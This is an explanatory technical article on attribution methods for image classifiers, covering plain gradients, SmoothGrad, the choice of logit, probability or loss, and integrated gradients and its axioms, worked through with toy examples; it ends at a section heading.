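# Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Hessian corrections for explaining image classifiers

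## What does it mean to credit part of an image for a classifier's decision?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "gazelle" or "school bus". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of coefficients set by training. Nobody can tell from reading those coefficients why a picture got its label. Attribution methods partly explain it. An attribution is a set of numbers, one per pixel or region, that divides the credit for the model's output among the parts of the image. Plotting the numbers in the shape of the image gives a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

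People mostly want such maps to check whether a classifier relies on the right thing. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) examines a network that distinguishes 200 bird species. For one image, the map for the top class highlighted a few spots of background, which suggests that the network was partly using something other than the bird. This inference holds only if the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model uses and not what a person would look at.

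Plain gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. Integrated gradients adds up these sensitivities between a reference image and the real one. Hessian corrections account for how the sensitivities change as the image changes. Methods like these often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of this disagreement to assumptions that users rarely see, and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". People make some of these assumptions before they pick a method, when they decide which output to explain and what "credit" means.

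### What the network computes

A picture enters the network as a list of numbers, x. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, so the list has 150,528 entries. This is a common size for classifiers that learn from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last layer of the network gives each class i a raw score z_i, its logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

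p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the predicted class. Training adjusts the coefficients to lower a loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Between the pixels and the logits lie layers that alternate weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step. In many image networks that step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For any given image, each ReLU either passes its input through or blocks it. As long as a change to the image is too small to switch any of them, the whole chain from pixels to logits amounts to a single linear function, which Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019),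 in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, write as

z = Wᵀx + b

Column i of W, written W_i, holds the slopes of logit i with respect to every pixel value, and b is a list of constants. A larger change switches some ReLUs and so changes W and b. The logits are therefore piecewise linear, with kinks where the pieces meet. Images exactly on a kink have no single slope, but they are so rare that Singla and colleagues ignore them. Softmax is a smooth curve, so the probabilities and the loss curve even where the logits are linear.

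### Slopes and curvature

Here f(x) is whichever output one wants to explain. Its gradient g is the list of slopes g_i = ∂f/∂x_i, where g_i is the change in f per unit change in pixel value i while the rest of the image stays the same. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives H_ij = ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j, where H_ij is the rate at which g_i changes as pixel value j changes. The off-diagonal entries record interactions between pixels, which the gradient cannot do. Nobody stores the full table, because with 150,528 pixel values it would have about 22.7 billion entries.

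Gradient and Hessian come together in the Taylor expansion, which approximates f near the image. For a change Δ in the pixel values,

f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The term gᵀΔ multiplies each pixel's change by its slope and adds up the results. The last term does the same for pairs of pixels, with the Hessian's entries as weights. For example, f(x) = x² has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so the first-order estimate for a step of 1 is 9 + 6 = 15. The second derivative is 2, so the last term adds ½ · 2 · 1² = 1, which gives the true value, 16. Curvature means this departure from a straight line or plane.

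Whether there is any curvature to correct for depends on the output being explained. Within each linear region of a ReLU network, a logit has zero Hessian, so the first-order expansion is exact until the change to the image crosses into another region. The loss of the same network at the same image generally has a nonzero Hessian.

### Logit, probability or loss

The choice of output also changes the gradient map. Suppose a network classifies images as cat or dog, and each image has two pixel values, a and b. The logits are 2a + b for cat and 2a − b for dog, so increasing a raises both logits equally (a could represent fur, perhaps), while increasing b raises the cat logit and lowers the dog logit. At a = b = 1, the logits are 3 and 1, and the confidence in "cat" is 0.88.

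| Output explained | Gradient for class c | Slopes for a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | W_c | 2 and 1 |
| Probability | p_c (W_c − Σ_i p_i W_i) | 0 and 0.21 |
| Loss, with c as the label | −(W_c − Σ_i p_i W_i) | 0 and −0.24 |

The logit's map gives most of the credit to the fur. The other two maps give it none, because more fur raises the cat and dog logits equally and so does not change the odds between cat and dog.

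In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) worked out how these gradients relate. For one image, the loss gradient is the probability gradient times −1/p_c. That factor is the same for every pixel, so taking absolute values and rescaling gives the same map for probability and loss. The maps can differ when a method combines gradients from several images, because p_c varies between images.

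The original gradient maps used logits. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained this choice in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when discussing a related technique, which generates an image that maximises a class's score. They wanted to concentrate on the class in question, whereas its probability can be raised merely by lowering the other classes' scores. Lerma and Lucas take the opposite view. A quantity that varies with the image can be added to every logit without changing any of the probabilities, but it can change the logit gradients arbitrarily. Two networks that make identical predictions around an image could therefore have quite different logit maps.

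Experiments confirm that the logit's map and the probability's map explain different things. Eriksson and colleagues took nine ImageNet networks and nudged each pixel in the direction that a map favoured, by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Following the logit gradient raised the logit, and following a map proportional to the probability gradient raised the probability. Calculus more or less guarantees both results, but it doesn't guarantee their other finding, that accuracy tracked the probability and not the logit. With the bird classifier, they took images where the runner-up species had a probability above 0.1 and blurred everything except the regions that counted in the runner-up's favour. They found these regions with Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse map from gradients at a late layer. The runner-up's share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461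 with the logit's map, and to 0.759 with the probability's. The probability is clearly the better thing to explain when the question is why the classifier chose one bird over another.

*GAUGE* (2026) points out that the gradient of the loss shrinks towards zero as confidence approaches one, while the gradient of the logit does not. Within a single map, this shrinkage is again a common factor that rescaling removes, but it is a drawback when comparing scores between images or adding them up along a path. The evidence conflicts on whether path methods therefore do better on logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods similar to integrated gradients did better on logits. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), switching from probability to logit lowered a path method's score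 in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. The two papers tested different methods with different scores, so neither refutes the other.

Papers also differ in which quantity they explain. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes logit gradients as the more common choice but uses the negative log-probability, and Singla and colleagues explain the loss. Differences between two published maps may therefore come partly from this choice and not only from the method.

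### What "credit" can mean

Even with the output settled, credit has more than one meaning. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates two of them with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The first meaning is local sensitivity, which the gradient measures. An extra dollar adds $10 to the prediction if it goes into the second investment but $1.05 if it goes into the first, so the second ranks higher. The other meaning is contribution, which needs a point of comparison, here a person who invested nothing. If someone put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the predicted $115,000 and the second for $10,000, which reverses the ranking.

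Both questions are legitimate, but confusing their answers leads to mistakes. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows how this happens on a simple regression problem. The plain gradient always gave features with a linear effect a score close to one, regardless of how much they had added to the particular prediction.

An image is compared with a baseline, often an all-black picture, and the choice of baseline can change the result. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) states the general principle that a feature's importance has meaning only relative to what is "missing". Methods that use a baseline usually aim for completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline.

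In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved that, for piecewise linear functions, one map cannot in general capture both sensitivity and contribution. For sensitivity, they required that the map stay the same as the image changes within one linear piece, as slopes do. For contribution, they required that the output be recoverable from the map and the image together, which is a broad form of completeness. A map cannot generally meet both requirements because a linear piece over D pixel values has D slopes and one constant, while the map has only D numbers.

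Credit can also reflect how pixels work in groups. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a bicycle is still recognisable with any one pixel missing, but much less so without a wheel, even though no single pixel of the wheel is important. Singla and colleagues therefore look for the joint change to at most k pixel values, within a fixed overall distance of the original image, that produces the highest loss. Each pixel's credit is the size of its change. With k = 1, this reduces to judging pixels one at a time.

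That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they replace the loss with its Taylor expansion and the hard limits with penalties. With only the first-order term and no limit on the number of pixels, the best joint change is proportional to the gradient, and the map is the sensitivity map again. Any difference from the sensitivity map must therefore come from the Hessian or the limit on the number of pixels.

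### From pixel scores to a picture

An attribution for a colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, most with no obvious scale and many negative. Singla and colleagues turn these numbers into a picture using a procedure from *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017). It loses some information at each step as it takes the absolute value of every number, adds up the three colours at each pixel, caps the sums at their 99th percentile and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

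Absolute values discard the sign, which distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it. Ancona and colleagues excluded such maps from their comparison for that reason. Smilkov and colleagues found that ImageNet maps looked clearer without signs. They suggest this is because a white ball on a dark background gives positive slopes and a dark ball on a bright background gives negative ones, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. This argument for dropping the sign works better for sensitivity than for contribution, where a negative value means that the pixel lowered the output.

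The order of the first two steps also matters. A pixel with +3 in red and −3 in blue scores 6 if one takes absolute values before summing, and 0 if one sums first. Simonyan and colleagues instead kept the largest absolute value among the three colours. None of these versions shows which colour the network responded to.

Scores are capped because a few pixels often have far larger slopes than the rest, and without a cap the picture may come out almost entirely black. Capping gives the top one per cent, some 500 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, the same value, so anyone who needs to know which pixels rank highest should sort them first. Rescaling then removes the overall size of the scores, so strong and faint responses look equally vivid and completeness no longer means anything. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, uses similar processing for evaluation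 as well as display: it takes absolute values and rescales every map to 0–1 before computing any metric. This lets it compare where the credit falls rather than how large the scores are, but its metrics then don't reward a method for getting the signs right.

Region scores usually come from adding up the pixel scores within a segment, a patch that belongs together, such as a wing. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, 2026) uses patches from Segment Anything, a general-purpose program for outlining objects, to guide which pixels it groups. Summing discards the layout inside the segment. If the scores are signed and complete, the region totals still add up to the same overall difference, but strong positive and negative evidence inside a region can cancel out. Absolute values can't cancel, so summing them favours large segments. For example, a wide stretch of faintly noisy sky can outscore a small bird. Dividing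 by area corrects this but hides the region's total credit.

### Two toy classifiers

Two functions small enough to work through by hand show how the methods differ. In both, x1 and x2 stand for two regions of an image, such as a bird's head and its wing. A value of 1 means the region is present, and 0 means it is blank. The image to explain is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0).

The saturating classifier is f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). Its output rises with x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. It comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which presents it as a tiny network with a single ReLU. The product classifier is f = x1 × x2.

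| Regions present | Saturating classifier | Product classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Head only | 1 | 0 |
| Wing only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Either region alone is enough to bring the saturating classifier's output to 1, while the product classifier requires both. Both classifiers' outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, so the credits in a complete attribution must sum to 1. The saturating classifier has two linear pieces that meet at a kink where x1 + x2 = 1, like the logits of a ReLU network. The product classifier has no kink, and its curvature comes entirely from the interaction between the two regions.

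## What does a plain gradient credit, and when does it miss the evidence?

Gradient saliency scores each pixel by the slope of a class's score with respect to that pixel, measured at the given image. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, where the score is wᵀx + b and the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, so they took the weights from its first-order Taylor expansion around the image. They also interpreted the pixels with the steepest slopes as those that need the least change to affect the score the most.

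### One backward pass

Back-propagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, finds all 150,528 slopes in a single pass. It starts with a slope of 1 at the chosen logit and works back through the layers, multiplying by the weights and adding the results where routes meet. The slope passes unchanged through an active ReLU and becomes zero at a blocked one, so a pixel's slope is a sum over every open route from that pixel to the logit. Some routes raise the logit and others lower it, and *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proves that the slope is the difference between two non-negative totals, one for each sign. A slope near zero can mean that the pixel has little connection to the logit or that two large totals cancel.

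Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition. They took the pixels above the 95th percentile of saliency as samples of the object's colours and those below the 30th as samples of the background, and a colour-segmentation program filled in the outline. The error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. That is respectable for a network that had learned only from image labels, and it shows that large gradients tend to lie on or near the object. But it is weak evidence that the maps are faithful to the classifier, because an accurate map of a classifier that relied on the background would do badly on this task.

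### Saturation and double counting

In the saturating toy classifier, f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), the ReLU receives 1 − 2 = −1 when both regions are present (x1 = x2 = 1). It outputs 0, and the gradient is (0, 0), even though the two regions together raised the output from 0 to 1. The gradient is correct, since a tiny change to the head or the wing doesn't change the output, but it measures sensitivity, and the user probably wanted to know each region's contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that blanking one region at a time fails in the same way, because the remaining region keeps the output at 1.

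Saturation occurs when a feature has a large overall effect but a flat slope at the image itself. Rescaling the gradient map can't help, because two features with zero gradient stay tied at zero. Integrated gradients avoids the problem by also using the slopes at images along the path from the baseline to the input.

For the product classifier, f = x1 × x2, the gradient gives too much credit rather than too little. The gradient is (x2, x1), which equals (1, 1) at the image. These values are correct as sensitivities, and removing either region would reduce the output to 0. But they are too large to be shares of the credit, because they sum to 2 and the total credit is only 1.

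### Multiplying by the input

A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. It therefore estimates each pixel's contribution relative to an all-zero baseline, which the user may not realise they have chosen. For a linear score the estimate is exact, because pixel i adds w_i x_i to the total.

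It fixes neither toy example. The saturating classifier still gives (0, 0), and the product classifier still gives (1, 1), which predicts that the output will drop by 2 when both regions go blank. Each slope is 1 only while the other region is fully present, so both shrink as the regions fade together. The second-order Taylor term, ½ ΔᵀHΔ, accounts for this. For the change Δ = (−1, −1), it equals +1, which brings the estimate from −2 to the correct −1.

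In a ReLU network whose layers have no added constants, doubling every pixel value doubles every logit, and the products of gradient and input sum exactly to the logit. Sarpong and Commey's statement that gradient times input is complete only for linear functions is therefore slightly too strict. Most networks do have constants, though, and a pixel map can't show the credit that belongs to them, which can be a large share. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of one ReLU with a threshold, max(0, x − 10). As x rises past 10, the slope changes from 0 to 1 and the input's credit jumps from zero to a little over 10, although the output is barely above zero. The missing −10 belongs to the constant.

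Multiplying the slopes by the pixel values tends to make the picture simpler and sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. A black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the slopes have none. The multiplication also hides every pixel whose value is zero. If zero means black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises it correctly. Which pixels disappear depends on how the programmer encoded the image. Simonyan and colleagues' network took images centred on zero, so pixels at the average value would disappear instead.

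### Why the maps look noisy

Raw gradient maps of real photographs are speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the object and often well outside it. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the slopes fluctuate with changes to the image too small to matter. They tested this by moving gradually from an image to a visually indistinguishable copy with faint random noise, tracking the slopes of a single pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the pixel's red, green and blue slopes varied widely, even relative to the largest slope in the image.

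The slopes of a ReLU network change abruptly at every kink the image crosses, which could produce this speckle. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied the effect in networks with random, untrained weights in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They measured the slope of their simplest model, which took a single number as input, at 256 evenly spaced points. The slope drifted gradually from point to point with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, so the slope at one point was no help in predicting the next. They proved that in a plain fully connected network the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer, which leaves about a thousandth after ten. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, greatly slow this decay when combined with a standard rescaling of the activations. The theorems apply to networks before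 training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect, so the theorems explain how speckle can arise but not how much of it a trained classifier has.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the speckle reflects the network's real use of fine detail rather than noise. On four image datasets, they trained networks that differed only in how much the ReLU was smoothed. The closer the activation came to a true ReLU, the more fine-grained the gradient maps became. This is good evidence that the speckle comes from the function the network has learned, not from how people compute or display the map. It is less clear whether the predictions depend on the speckle, because many small wrinkles in a function can make its slopes erratic while hardly changing its output.

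### What SmoothGrad averages

SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the image many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy, and averages:

M(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k)

Each ε_k is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The maps looked best with σ at 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and changed little beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, the researchers judged the results consistently more coherent than raw gradients or integrated gradients, but they judged by eye because they had no correct answers to compare against. Adding noise to the images during training also made the maps cleaner, on top of the improvement from averaging.

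With enough copies, the average of the signed slopes equals the gradient of a version of f blurred over nearby images, so SmoothGrad's map is faithful to a smoother model than the original network. Sarpong and Commey's formula takes absolute values before averaging, which breaks this equivalence. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference between the smoothed map and the original network's map an explanation gap, and they treat it as a loss of faithfulness. If the fine variations that blurring removes don't matter to the prediction, the loss may be acceptable, but one can't tell from the smoothed map whether they do.

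Smoothing barely changes either toy result. In the saturating classifier, the slopes are nonzero only when noise pushes x1 + x2 below 1. With σ = 0.2, that happens in about one noisy copy in 5,000, so the average slope is about 0.0002. In the product classifier, the noise averages out and the slopes stay at (1, 1). SmoothGrad averages out erratic variation in the slopes near the image, so it does little for saturation, where the output is flat over a wide area.

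There are also objections to the noise itself. Adding it to a black pixel gives a value below black half the time, so the network receives images that no camera could produce. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range values, and puts that share as high as 12.6 per cent. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) cites work in which SmoothGrad suppresses broad patterns as well as fine ones and its maps change drastically with the choice of σ.

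### The loss gradient compares classes

Everything so far applies to whichever output one differentiates. The loss gradient has a structure of its own, which follows from two steps of calculus. For an image with label c, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the second term with respect to z_i is exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is the probability p_i. The first term contributes −1 for the labelled class and nothing for the others. Writing y_i for a number that is 1 for the labelled class and 0 otherwise, ∂L/∂z_i = p_i − y_i. The chain rule then combines these with the logit gradients W_i:

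∇L = Σ_i (p_i − y_i) W_i

Since 1 − p_c is the total probability of the rival classes, the same sum can be written as

∇L = −Σ_{i≠c} p_i (W_c − W_i)

Each term is the difference between the labelled class's logit gradient and a rival's, weighted by the rival's probability. Suppose a classifier gives 0.90 to "gazelle", 0.09 to "impala" and 0.01 to the other 998 classes together. Nine tenths of the weight falls on the difference between the gazelle and impala gradients. Pixels that raise both logits equally cancel out of that difference, as the fur did in the cat and dog example. The logit gradient W_c doesn't compare the labelled class with any rival.

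The same structure appears in coarser maps. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that a Grad-CAM map of the probability is a weighted sum of differences between the class's logit map and those of rival classes. Eriksson and colleagues also applied the contrastive approach to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and reported good results.

The weighting gives almost no credit to evidence that has already ruled out a rival class, because that class's probability is now tiny. The legs and fur that ruled out "school bus" may be essential to the decision, yet they get little credit at the final image. This is also saturation, but in the softmax, and it can occur even where the logits are perfectly linear.

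### The softmax-shift objection

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) object to logit gradients because the same function g(x) can be added to every logit without changing the probabilities or the loss, as Lerma and Lucas also point out. Adding g(x) multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, exp(g(x)), which cancels. But it changes each logit gradient from W_i to W_i + ∇g, and g can be anything.

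In the cat-and-dog example, the logits were 2a + b and 2a − b, where a is fur, and fur had a slope of 2 in the cat's map. Subtracting 2a from both logits leaves b and −b, which is enough to reduce that slope to 0. Adding 10a to both original logits instead raises it to 12. The confidence in "cat" is 0.88 in all three networks.

The loss gradient escapes because its weights sum to zero. The probabilities p_i add up to 1 and so do the y_i, hence

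Σ_i (p_i − y_i)(W_i + ∇g) = Σ_i (p_i − y_i) W_i + ∇g · 0

The probability gradient is the loss gradient multiplied by −p_c, so adding the same quantity to every logit doesn't change it either. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier, using a quantity that depends strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. The addition badly distorted the Grad-CAM maps of the logit, which should have located a soccer ball, but did not change the maps of the probability.

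Adding the same arbitrary pattern to every class's map changes no probability, which matters most when people train on the maps. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, wanted bird classifiers to ignore the background. Their starting network's accuracy fell from 98 to 41 per cent when land birds appeared by water and water birds on land. If they penalised background credit in a single class's map, which amounts to gradient times input at the last convolutional layer, training could lower the penalty by changing the shared pattern without changing the network's behaviour. They therefore subtract one class's map from another's, which removes the shared pattern. The full set of differences for a class determines its probability exactly, while a single logit map does not.

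The objection shows that predictions alone do not determine a logit map, but not that ordinary training produces a misleading g. The logit gradient is still the true slope of a quantity the particular network computes. There is also some evidence in its favour. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* found that gradient methods located the relevant region better when they explained logits, although their overall performance fluctuated between the two choices.

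Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that logit maps of ordinary networks look so sensible when they could look like anything. They suggest that a classifier contains an accidental model of what images of each class look like. If exp(z_i) is read as an unnormalised probability density over images of class i, the logit gradient points towards more typical images of that class. To test this, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that pushed this implied density towards the real distribution of images or away from it. They replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest and recorded the accuracy. Maps from the networks pushed towards the real distribution did better than those from the ordinary network, and maps from the network pushed away did worst.

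In a second experiment, gradients borrowed from the better-aligned networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels more accurately than its own gradients did. This is hard to reconcile with the usual reading of gradient maps, because at least some of what people see in such a map must come from the statistics of photographs and not from the particular classifier. Much of the effect may come from smoothness rather than density, however, since a simple penalty on the size of the gradient worked about as well as the density penalty. The gradient penalty also produced more recognisable synthetic images. An independent classifier got 80 per cent of them right, against 73 per cent with the density penalty and 59 per cent for the ordinary network.

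### When one gradient is informative

If we take the gradient of the loss instead, the map can't change unless the loss does, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that a tiny change in the loss can still change the map a lot. For example, adding a wave of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 to the loss changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its slopes by as much as 10. When a prediction is very confident, the loss gradient is already close to zero, so even much smaller disturbances can outweigh it.

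Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalise this worry as a theorem in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They consider a user who knows the model's function class and its output at one point. An explanation is informative if, for some finite sample of other points, it rules out a pattern of predictions that the user would otherwise have considered possible. Even by this weak standard, a single gradient is uninformative when the class contains all differentiable functions, or all those with bounded slopes. The proof alters a function in a tiny neighbourhood of the point, giving it any desired gradient there without changing its predictions on the sample.

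The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast it can change, or if the user knows that it is stable around the point in question. The formal setting is tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave image classifiers to future work. The negative result also concerns what a user can safely conclude when they know only that the model belongs to a broad class, and a particular trained network may be far smoother than the worst case. Still, the result suggests that anyone publishing a gradient map should report how much the map changes when the image changes slightly.

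Training affects this stability. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* links larger learning rates to lower curvature of the loss with respect to the image, and finds that the resulting gradient maps are harder to disturb. The mathematical argument relies on idealised assumptions about training, but experiments on several architectures support it. Using larger learning rates takes about a quarter of the computation needed to penalise curvature directly.

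In a ReLU network, a logit's Hessian at the image is zero no matter how close the nearest kink is, so it can't be used to show that the logit map is stable.

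## What does integrated gradients credit, and how much depends on the baseline and the path?

Integrated gradients averages the gradients at many images between a baseline and the real image, so it can credit evidence that has saturated. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) adapted the method from the Aumann–Shapley rule, which economists use to divide the cost of a project among participants who demand different amounts of it.

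### Averaging slopes along a line

Call the image x and the baseline x′. The images x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1, form a straight line between them. With a black baseline the line is a fade-in, because every intermediate image is a dimmed copy of the photograph. The credit for pixel value i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the pixel's average slope along the line, and the factor in front of it is how much the pixel changes. Gradient times input has the same form, but it assumes a baseline of zeros and uses only the slope at the image.

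In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced images:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) Σ_{k=1}^{m} ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

The program blends the baseline and the image in m proportions, back-propagates once per blend, averages the m gradient maps and multiplies the average by x − x′. The credits should add up to f(x) − f(x′), and if they don't, m is too small. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of this difference, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. A map can therefore take a few hundred times as much computation as a plain gradient, but a graphics processor can process many blends at once.

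On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both regions have the value α. The product classifier's gradient there is (α, α), so each component averages 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1. The saturating classifier's gradient is (1, 1) until x1 + x2 reaches 1 at α = 1/2, and (0, 0) after that, so each component also averages 1/2. Integrated gradients multiplies these averages by the change in each region, which is 1. Both classifiers therefore get the attribution (0.5, 0.5), which sums to the output of 1. The plain gradient at the image was (1, 1) for the product classifier and (0, 0) for the saturating one.

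With 20 steps, the finite sum averages the product classifier's slopes at 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. This gives 0.525 per region, so the total is 5 per cent too high. Taking the slope at the middle of each step removes the error in this case.

Integrated gradients gives the two classifiers the same attributions, even though one needs both regions and the other needs only one of them. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what would happen if the bird's head were hidden. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features.

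### Three axioms and a short proof

Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients with axioms rather than experiments because every test they could think of failed to separate three sources of error: the altered test images, a flawed model and a flawed attribution method.

The first axiom behind integrated gradients is sensitivity. If the image and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get nonzero credit. The plain gradient can violate this axiom because a saturated feature has a slope of zero. The axiom has little to do with the local sensitivity that a gradient measures.

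Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Gradients satisfy it automatically. DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, does not, because it passes finite differences instead of slopes back through the layers, and the chain rule fails for finite differences. The axiom does not answer the softmax-shift objection, because two networks with equal probabilities but different logits are different functions if one is explaining the logits. Adding g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the integrated gradients of g to every class's map.

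Completeness takes two lines to prove:

d/dα f(x′ + α(x − x′)) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∂f/∂x_i

f(x) − f(x′) = Σ_i IG_i(x)

The first line is the chain rule, with the slopes taken at the blended image, and integrating both sides from α = 0 to 1 gives the second. The proof needs f to be continuous and to have a gradient at almost every point on the line. ReLU networks nearly always meet these conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give max(x1, x2) as an exception. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along its kink, so integrated gradients is undefined for that line. The proof works for any baseline, so passing the check on the sum shows that the arithmetic is accurate but not that the baseline was sensible.

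### Is it the only method with these properties?

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is unique, but their argument relies on two claims that are false as stated. The first is that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and the dummy axiom. A path method follows a route, straight or not, from the baseline to the image and adds up each pixel's slope times its change along the way. Linearity means that the credits for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their credits, and the dummy axiom requires zero credit for an input that the function ignores. The second claim is that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

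*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) disproved the first, which rested on a theorem about cost sharing, where the cost never falls when someone demands more and nobody's share is negative. A logit can fall as a pixel brightens, so the theorem doesn't carry over, and nothing rules out paths that double back. For the product classifier, one such path first goes around the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then takes the straight line to (1, 1). On the loop, adding the wing while the head is present gives the wing +1, and removing the head while the wing is present gives the head −1. The other two sides of the square leave the output at 0. The straight line then adds 0.5 to each, so the head ends up with −0.5 and the wing with 1.5. This method satisfies all four axioms, but the head's share is negative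 even though adding the head never lowers the output. The original theorem covers only paths that don't double back and averages of such paths, none of which could give the head a negative share here.

Lerma and Lucas gave the counterexample to the second claim. The symmetry requirement applies only when two inputs have the same value in the baseline and the same value in the image, so a path can follow the straight line in those cases, bend in all others, and still meet the requirement.

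Sundararajan and colleagues themselves pointed out another alternative, the Shapley value, which switches features from baseline to image one at a time and averages over every possible order. For f = min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, while the Shapley value gives each input half. They thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer, though the Shapley value takes far more computation for an image.

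Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the uniqueness claim in four ways, each with its own axioms. One version singles out integrated gradients among all methods that take a function, an image and a baseline. It covers smooth functions that equal their own Taylor series near every point, and networks built from such functions and ReLUs, wherever the integral exists. Besides linearity and completeness, it assumes three axioms:

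- Non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls on any route from the baseline to the image that doesn't double back, no input gets negative credit.
- Affine scale invariance: changing an input's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the credits unchanged.
- Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input's credit is proportional to its value.

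The saturating classifier depends only on x1 + x2, so proportionality and completeness together determine its attributions, (0.5, 0.5). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for investors sharing a return than for the inputs of a classifier. They also doubt that any single method is best, because no cost-sharing rule has every desirable property. The axioms take the baseline as given, so they provide no basis for choosing one.

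### A black baseline cannot credit a black object

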